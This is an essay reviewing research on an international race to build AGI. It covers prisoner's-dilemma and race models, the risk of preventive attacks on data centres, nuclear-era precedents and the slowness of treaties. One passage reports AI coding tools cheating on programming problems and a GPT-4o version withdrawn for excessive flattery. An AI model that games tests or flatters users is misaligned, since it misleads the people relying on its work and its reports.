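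The atomic bomb has been used to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily on it. Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but physicists calculated that this was improbable before the Americans went ahead with the first test, so the test is a weaker example of recklessness than it seems.

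The missile race of the 1950s is better evidence that ignorance can fuel a race. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These figures show how fast the United States armed, but they are little evidence of how careful it was.

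*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. They may start with different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of learning more in each period. There are three levels of knowledge, and the technology is safe at the highest. Below that level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Here e is the enmity between the states, which is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If the contest never ends, both get a payoff between 0 and −e.

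Whether catching up is dangerous here depends on how hostile the laggard is and how effective its technology is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, waits while it is behind and becomes willing to take risks once it draws level, so a closer race is riskier. For a very hostile laggard with fairly effective technology, a dangerous gamble is the best hope while it is behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this, because in their game the weaker team never gets to deploy anything.

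The hostile laggard matters most for the turbulence scenario, in which rivals fear that the leader will dominate them. If Stafford and colleagues are right, keeping such a rival just behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up, and a theft that closed the gap might calm the rival. This is a shaky guide to policy, because outsiders would struggle to judge how hostile the rival is or how well its second-rate technology works.

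Better safety technology can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster on each attempt is below about 17 per cent. At slightly higher risks the laggard can hold off, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. The risk per attempt would have to fall further to offset this.

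### Dilemmas and shared dangers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a simpler choice, in which each of two countries can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate and give less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to w.

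A country whose rival is cautious therefore has a reason to accelerate if

(0.5 − w) × (A − B) > c

In that case the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. An invented example with A = 10, B = 2 and w = 0.25 makes the gain from accelerating 2, and gives these payoffs:

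| Choices | Shared cost c = 1 | Shared cost c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With the higher cost, neither country wants to accelerate first. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would then get 3 instead of 1. Accelerating remains the better response however high the shared cost becomes if, as assumed, the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second accelerator raised the cost from 3 to 6, both countries would get 0 by accelerating together, and a country that expected its rival to accelerate would do better to stay cautious and get 1.

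They also let the race run for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Meanwhile the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI. If each commits itself to one pace, mutual caution is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − w)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is the return per round if both are cautious and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With the lower cost in the table, C must exceed F by 0.11 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and by 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard even before then, because customers tend to reward whoever has the best model, which would make F larger than C. The countries could instead threaten each other with permanent acceleration if either breaks ranks, but only if each can tell when the other has done so.

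*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the options open to the United States and China. In its first game, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and each strengthens the incentive to compete. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition can support restraint. Root does find possible conditions for cooperating to support nonproliferation once he includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

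In both sets of games, cooperation becomes easier when the shared danger is large compared with the prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree on how large the danger is. But a government that thinks the danger is small will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger is actually large.

### Signs of corner-cutting

Brundage cites companies' behavior as evidence that competition already lowers safety. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. In their reports on new models, they typically described outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

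Brundage accepts that companies tested for less time partly because they had become better at testing, but argues that if this were the whole explanation, they would have been fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code and similar tools reported that the systems cheated on programming problems. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Companies may also have tested for less time because they were releasing smaller improvements more often, and nobody knows whether another month of testing would have stopped the cheating. The clauses about relaxing safeguards are more direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the companies themselves wrote that a competitor's conduct could lower their standards. This evidence doesn't show how a government would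 behave if it feared for its survival, though it would presumably feel the pressure more strongly.

### Whether to race

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build AGI, so the right side should build it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. They say the argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who that owner is, and a rival is racing or will race. Supporters add that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to help with the research.

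The model by Armstrong and colleagues lends this some support. In it, only the winner's level of safety affects the risk, so if one side is by nature more careful, everyone is better off if that side wins. A longer lead also allows more safety. If North could double its lead over South from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 per cent. But this works only if North gains the extra lead without giving up precautions, and is then willing to use it for safety. A government that thinks each month of its lead is vital to national security may never find a good moment to do so.

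Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing destroys the conditions that make safety research useful. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour achieves little if the race keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Even perfect alignment would not stop a country from starting a preventive war, or the owner of an obedient AI from misusing it. Legislation and diplomacy can help with those dangers, but they don't speed up much when AI development does.

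They also question the prize. A decisive advantage may require a very long lead, which a rival can cut short by stealing the model, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up whoever can steal from it. They illustrate the argument up to this point with three sets of payoffs, and say that only the ranking of the numbers matters:

| View of the race | Neither races | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
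| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After counting the added dangers | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| After doubting the prize as well | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that took its rival's choice as fixed would still have no reason to hold back.

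Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's decision affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does. Racing is then worth 1, while holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that this chance was still open to influence, because governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than losing.

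Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at one another's progress and may miscalculate. A faster race would shorten that period, provided each side could see roughly how far the other had got. She admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that conceals it, and racing gives both a motive for secrecy. Her argument also concerns war more than AI safety. If greater openness showed two bitter rivals that they were nearly level in a decisive race, they might fear a surprise less but be more willing to drop their precautions.

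## When rivals might attack the leader's AI programme

A government that can neither catch up with the leader nor steal its models might try to wreck the leader's AI programme instead. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, malware, sabotage, assassination or threats. These methods differ greatly in how outrageous the victim would find them and in how easily it could identify the attacker.

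Mueller distinguishes preventive attacks from preemptive ones, which are meant to strike first when an enemy is about to attack. An attack on the leader's AI would usually be preventive, because the leader need not be planning to attack anyone. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

### Why states fight when both would lose

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept, so there should be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives an example. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville could hand over 80 per cent of what they would be fighting for, and both would avoid the losses of a war.

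In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One of his two main answers was private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and determination, and has reasons to mislead the rival about both. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

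AI makes this kind of deception easier because satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable they are. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that a state with a new military technology may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to study it and respond. The state therefore keeps quiet, and its rivals refuse concessions they would make if they knew about the technology. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might also enter a confrontation without realizing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems.

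Fearon's other main answer was the commitment problem. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, so a promise is believable only if breaking it would leave the state that made it worse off. The leader in AI might sincerely offer to share its wealth and leave its rivals alone, but once it became strong enough, nobody could make it keep its word. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence on its own is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He stresses that rivals could tolerate the superintelligence itself. If the leader could guarantee its own good behaviour, they would much prefer a share of the proceeds to the risk of nuclear war.

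Fearon gave less weight to a third explanation, that some prizes are impossible to divide. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that this too is a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Powell also identified a large, fast shift in power as the common feature of several kinds of commitment problem.

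His condition for war uses these quantities:

- B is the total value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future.
- D is what the declining state can secure by fighting now.
- R is what the rising state can secure by fighting now.
- R′ is what the rising state could secure by fighting after the shift.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, converts future values into present ones.

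The rising state will not settle for less than R′ once it is strong, so the most that it can offer the declining state for keeping the peace is B − δR′. The declining state attacks if it can get more than that by fighting:

D > B − δR′

The same condition can be written as

δR′ − R > B − (D + R)

War follows if the rising state's position improves from one period to the next by more than the two states would jointly waste by fighting now. The speed of the shift therefore matters. A rising state that grows slowly can make a concession at each step that is large enough to keep the declining state from attacking, but one that grows quickly has nothing large enough to hand over in time.

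### A worked example

Suppose that everything the two states can divide today is worth 1 and everything they will divide later is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes it all. The rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 5 per cent chance once the leader has put its new AI to use. War costs each side 0.1. If the rival fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 11 − 0.1 = 5.4

If it keeps the peace, the leader can give it the whole of the present, worth 1. Later, the rival could expect only 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, and the leader would have no reason to offer more than that. Peace is then worth at most

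1 + 0.4 = 1.4

The rival attacks, even though both sides would do better with an equal split of 5.5 each than with war. The leader would promise that split, but it can hand over only 1 immediately. For the other 4.5, the rival would have to rely on the goodwill of a leader that no longer had anything to fear. Powell's condition is slightly more favourable to peace, because it leaves the rival everything that the leader could not win by fighting later, which raises the value of peace to 1.6. In his terms, the shift is worth 4, and the two states would waste only 0.2 by fighting.

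A smaller shift would not lead to war. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, peace would be worth 5.4, the same as attacking.

The rival might also be unsure whether the AI will change the balance of power at all. If it doesn't, the odds stay even and the rival can hold out for what an even fight would bring. Suppose war costs each side 4. Attacking now is worth 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. Waiting brings 1 for the present, plus a further 5 − 4 = 1 if the shift never comes. If it does come, the rival gets nothing more, because fighting would cost more than it could hope to win. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless the shift is more than 50 per cent likely. Other costs give these results:

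| Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Attack pays if the chance of the shift is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 11% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4.5 or more | 1 or less | Never |

Unless the losses from war would be very large, a fairly small chance of being overtaken is enough to justify attacking. Beyond that point, the chance needed rises steeply. A nuclear war would cause losses greater than the value of everything the two states have to divide, so the decision depends heavily on how likely the rival thinks a limited attack is to escalate. If the loss is 0.1 from a limited war and 20 from a nuclear one, an escalation chance of about 22 per cent brings the average loss to 4.5, at which attacking is never worthwhile.

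All of these numbers are invented, and the example rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that both states agree on the odds, and that war would do them the same amount of damage before or after the shift. The leader can concede everything at stake in the present, will fully exploit its later strength, and need not fear a third country's response if it breaks a promise. The example also assumes that a war would settle the contest permanently.

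The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. A raid on data centres would not decide who owns everything from then on, and might only delay the leader. The shift reduces the rival's share of whatever the states have yet to divide by 45 percentage points. If that total is worth 10 units, the rival loses 4.5. A raid that postponed the shift while the states divided a further 1 unit would save the rival only about 0.45. The raid would be worthwhile only if the rival lost less than that by carrying it out, unless it could use the delay to catch up or to negotiate a lasting agreement.

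Fearon's later work casts doubt on the size of the shift. If he is right that superintelligence would not remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, such a power could still secure far more than the 5 per cent in the example. Threats against it would achieve little on matters it cared about enough, because it could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. This would give a nuclear-armed rival a good reason not to attack, despite the motive described in Fearon's earlier theory, which is the best known on the subject.

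The promise might also become easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help states make binding commitments. Cotton-Barratt considers using AI systems to arbitrate treaties, but he expects the danger to grow before these systems are good enough or trusted enough to help.

### How likely an attack is

In the most direct assessment, a RAND working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available methods of preventing it, the costs of those methods, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

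The first three correspond closely to parts of the worked example. The fourth relaxes one of its assumptions, because a leader who expects to be able to live with a stronger rival has much less reason to fight it. Power shifts all the time, and most declining states do not expect their rivals to ruin them, which may help explain why Burdette and Demelash are less worried than the theory alone would suggest.

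Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. The attacker would also need to believe that force could work without setting off a general war. Slow adoption of AI lowers the risk because states that are behind feel they have time to catch up. Dispersed and well-protected data centres also lower it, because an attack on them is less likely to succeed.

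Even if they are right that war is unlikely, lesser attacks may not be. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers more broadly to preventive military action, but it still rates only war as improbable. A government that would never bomb a data centre might be willing to corrupt a training run. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would require very little of the attacker, so even a tiny chance of success could make them worth trying.

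Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits poorly with the turbulence scenario, in which the laggard attacks. Going by the worked example, this may be because a laggard must guess, before AGI exists, whether it will work and how much it will matter. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, so it is more certain of what it would lose if others had it too, and its AI may make an attack easier. The leader might then bomb the laggards, and fear of that would give them another reason to strike early.

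*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, is much more pessimistic. It says that a state can avoid a significant risk of great-power war only if it can keep its project secret, or if its adversaries don't realize how important superintelligence is or think they can win the race themselves. The last of these implies that a close race might be more peaceful than a lopsided one, since a government with a fair chance of winning has less reason to risk war. However, a close race might also have the fewest safety precautions.

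The list is incomplete, however. An adversary may understand how important AI is, expect to lose the race and still prefer to wait. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, because it expects to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. And if they found Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons convincing, they might decide that they could survive losing the race.

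IAPS identifies two conditions for a Chinese attack. China must expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence, and it must choose to act on that expectation. Either condition could fail without the other. For example, a government might expect disaster and still hold back because war looked worse.

American analysts have also considered whether the United States might be the attacker. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US officials rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. It also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. CNAS recommends these preparations even though it doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since whoever owned it would still have to turn it into wealth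 and power.

### What leaders believe and what they can't see

Two things have to happen before the AI race leads to war. AI must give some leaders a stronger motive to use force, and those leaders must then decide that force is worth the risks. If beliefs matter more than facts, as Mueller argues, they matter at both stages. He thinks the debate concentrates on the motive and neglects the decision.

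A RAND exercise gives a little evidence that beliefs matter. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their advice, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

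Clark concludes from the work of Burdette and Demelash that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them uninformed seems reckless. Cotton-Barratt favours telling them. He accepts that their ignorance might occasionally lead to a better outcome, but considers it far too fragile to rely on.

Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous. She bases this view on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If those states cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst and may decide that striking is safer than facing a stronger adversary later. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over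 Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that AGI itself might reduce such misunderstandings, because governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine.

Kreps has a good answer to the problem of private information, but not to the commitment problem. In the first version of the worked example, both states know everything and the rival still attacks. When the rival is unsure, openness can calm a government that is already inclined to attack, but it can also alarm one that is not. Suppose war costs 4. A rival that puts the chance of the shift at 40 per cent waits, but if it learned the truth, it would attack in the 40 per cent of cases in which the shift was coming. A rival that puts the chance at 60 per cent attacks at once, but learning the truth first would prevent war in the 40 per cent of cases in which the shift was not coming.

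Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. If AGI does arrive within a decade, the ambiguous period will be shorter than Kreps feared, but that won't give the governments the openness her argument depends on.

Rivals may never reach a clear moment when an attack seems necessary. One reader of Delaney's essay expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to spread as gradually as those of computers did. Another put the chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage below 10 per cent and thought governments would be sceptical too. A gradual change would fit Powell's theory of peaceful adjustment, although a government that noticed it late might experience it as sudden.

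Cotton-Barratt divides the danger of all-out war into two kinds. In some circumstances no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest, which he calls fundamental instability. In others such an arrangement exists, but governments fail to find it or trust it in time. They may misread the strategic position, hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. Some leaders might also gain personally from a war that harmed their country, and a dictator who expected AI to keep him in power would need to worry less about public opinion. Cotton-Barratt thinks the second kind of danger would be easier to prevent, partly because research and education can help.

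The second kind of failure also makes the worked example less reassuring. The damage a war would do deters only governments that foresee it, and an attacker may wrongly expect its strike to remain limited. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and could encourage states to automate nuclear launches. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and weaker states that are losing ground might want a similar system. Rendall and colleagues also cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI programmed to expect rational behaviour might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Miles Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another so quickly that they cause serious damage before anyone can intervene.

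### Preventive attacks in the nuclear age

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It could see that the monopoly would end, and according to the forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured striking the Soviet Union first. American leaders held back because the consequences would have been extreme.

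The four variables of Burdette and Demelash help to explain this restraint. American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb to come several years later than it did, so the shift seemed distant. The United States had few bombs in the first years after the war, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe in response to a strike. A strike also might not have ended the Soviet programme. Even after the shift, the United States would still have its own nuclear weapons, whereas rivals of the leading AI state might fear that superintelligence would leave them with no defence. The episode shows that a state may let its monopoly end without going to war, but it is a single case, and using force to keep the monopoly would have been unusually risky.

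The Soviet Union's position was closer to that of the rivals in the turbulence scenario. It faced a leader with a powerful new weapon and responded with espionage and a crash programme of its own. However, it had no practical way to bomb American laboratories, so its restraint is weak evidence about how a modern state would behave if it could attack a data centre with missiles or malware.

Later American governments considered preventive attacks and decided against them. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994. Both countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Bombing Yongbyon would probably have led to a war that devastated Seoul.

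Other governments did attack, with mixed results:

| Attack | Immediate damage | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor | Iraq began a larger secret enrichment effort; historians dispute whether the raid delayed a bomb |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, 2007 | Destroyed the reactor | Syria made no known attempt to rebuild it |
| The Stuxnet computer worm at Natanz, Iran, around 2009–2010 | Damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them; estimates of the delay range from very little to about two years |
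| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Severely damaged the main enrichment sites | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years |

None of these targets belonged to a nuclear-armed state, and the attackers could identify a few sites that were essential to the programme. The United States and China would both be much more dangerous to attack, and their AI industries offer many more targets. If either had hidden copies of its models' weights in several places, it could lose a data centre without losing the AI that ran there. An attack can also persuade its victim to try harder and in greater secrecy, as in the Iraqi case.

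An AI programme may be a more tempting target than a nuclear programme in one respect. A delay of a few months could eliminate an AI developer's lead if it was only a few months ahead, but would be of limited use against a nuclear programme that could then resume. The attacker would need to keep its own AI programme running in the meantime, which would be difficult if the victim retaliated against the attacker's data centres.

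### Wartime strikes on data centres

Data centres became military targets in 2026, though not in an attempt to stop AI progress. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain early in that year's Gulf conflict. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted banking and consumer services across a wide area. On 11 March a missile hit a data centre in Tehran linked to the state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech cites a newspaper report that American or Israeli forces had apparently fired it. It also cites reports of an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and a claim by Iranian state media that Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

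These sites handled ordinary computing, including bank records and salary payments. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that AI training, by contrast, can require clusters of more than 100,000 specialized processors, and that a single training run may soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. It adds that developers can run a trained model on other infrastructure, which uses about half as much power as a training facility. An attack on a large training centre could therefore delay the next model while leaving the current one in service elsewhere.

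The Washington Times (2026) reported that, in the same conflict, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. This was a threat to retaliate, whereas a preventive attacker, fearing what the AI might become, would have had a reason to strike even if the Americans spared the grid.

The strikes do show that governments are willing to hit commercial data centres, and that even moderate damage can have wide effects. This helps in estimating whether a preventive attack would work, but not how much anyone wants to launch one. Mueller had anticipated this kind of case, noting that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or gain a bargaining advantage. The leader's AI programme could then suffer the attack that the turbulence scenario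 describes, even though the war had nothing to do with AI.

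## How rapid change and rivalry weaken international coordination

An attack on another country's AI programme would probably end most cooperation between the two governments, but cooperation can also break down without an attack. Rapid change makes old agreements less suited to current conditions, and rivals are slow to negotiate new ones.

### Why agreements fray

Bostrom and colleagues don't explain why turbulence weakens agreements, but one reason is that governments write agreements to suit the conditions at the time, which can then change. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and went on to build a large force of such missiles. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian cheating but also cited China's missiles.

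Turbulence also shortens planning horizons, which does a different kind of damage, because a government keeps its word partly for the sake of benefits still to come. Suppose that an agreement brings a state 1 unit of benefit a year, that cheating would end it, and that each year it has a probability s of still being useful the next. The expected future benefit is then

s / (1 − s)

This comes to 19 units if s is 95 per cent, 4 if it is 80 per cent and only 1 if it is 50 per cent. A state that could gain 5 units by cheating would keep the agreement at 95 per cent but break it at 80 or 50 per cent, even if it had become no more hostile.

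Within countries, Bostrom and colleagues expect governments either to rush through bad rules or to write good ones that technology then overtakes. It is hard to avoid one mistake without risking the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence they want will arrive before the risks or benefits become permanent, and warns that waiting for certainty may be dangerous.

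Bostrom and colleagues think the problem may be even worse between countries, where institutions are weaker, cultures differ more, and well-considered norms usually take years or decades to develop. A parliament can amend a bad law the following year, but changing a treaty usually requires the consent of governments that may have benefited from the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues would therefore like the world to be able to impose global arrangements much faster than it can negotiate and ratify treaties. Failing that, they want it to be able to slow AI down.

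### Winners, losers and old bargains

Turbulence also changes who has power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways AI could concentrate it: income could move from workers to the owners of capital, the first developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and automated surveillance could let a regime rule without broad support. People could also gain standing through lucky bets or lose it because their skills become obsolete. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme versions of these changes are more likely during an AI revolution than in ordinary times, without claiming that any of them is likely.

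An upheaval can reshuffle people's positions in two ways. One resembles a lottery in which the rich hold more tickets, so that each person's expected position is the same as their present one. In the other, everyone puts their position into an urn and draws one at random. The lottery hurts anyone who dislikes risk, while the urn, on average, benefits people at the bottom at the expense of those at the top. If this also applies to states, a weak state might welcome an upheaval of the second kind that a strong state would try hard to prevent.

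Governments can react to losses before they happen. Dafoe notes that people who expect a technology to displace them often resist it before it does, and that the expected rise and fall of countries can lead to aggression. He adds that losses from disruption are often hard to identify beforehand, so they are hard to insure against or cover in contracts. A state that expects to fall behind therefore has a reason to abandon bargains based on its old position, and nobody can easily promise it the right compensation.

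Rising states may abandon agreements too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan accepted this ratio, but in 1934 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

Bostrom and colleagues see an opportunity for agreement while nobody knows who will create superintelligence, because most actors should favour sharing the gains as a form of insurance. Suppose one of two states will win a prize of 100, and each values any sum at its square root, so the first 50 is worth more to it than the second. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 25, so both will accept an equal split. A state that puts its own chance above about 71 per cent will refuse. If both are overconfident and each puts its chance at 75 per cent, each will demand at least 56,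 and no division can satisfy both.

This is a good argument for negotiating early. It doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the winner could still refuse to pay.

### Treaties and the pace of AI

Major arms treaties have usually taken years to negotiate and bring into force. The last column of the table shows how many times AI capability would double in that time if it doubled every seven months, the rate METR measured for the length of tasks AI can complete.

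| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 |
| SALT I (missile limits) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 5 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 11 |
| START I (cuts in long-range weapons) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 21 |
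| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 29 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 3 |

New START was quick partly because the same two countries had been negotiating about the same weapons for forty years. Countries have no comparable experience with AI, which can also change greatly in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took slightly more than four years to get from a first draft to entry into force. In the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models went from writing grammatical nonsense to answering difficult questions about law and science. Forethought estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as GPT-2.

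The mismatch would grow if AI sped up technology in general, as Forethought expects. It estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the systems become 10 times as efficient and available computing power grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI and human researchers were contributing equally and both trends continued, total research effort would rise about 13-fold in the following year. Forethought concludes that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

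More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, especially where research depends on slow experiments. Forethought accepts this for fields such as drug development and expects mathematics and computer science to speed up most. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to change economies, diplomats will have much longer to adapt.

Forethought illustrates a tenfold acceleration by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

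Rapid change is dangerous because some things, including human thought and the timetables of institutions, don't speed up with the rest. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's main letters. That was about 4 per cent of the crisis, but it would have been more than a third if events had moved ten times faster. Forethought compares the problem to technology advancing at its historical rate while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

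AI advisers might help governments keep up, though Forethought thinks human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. Diplomats can also write treaties that adapt. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including those invented after it was written.

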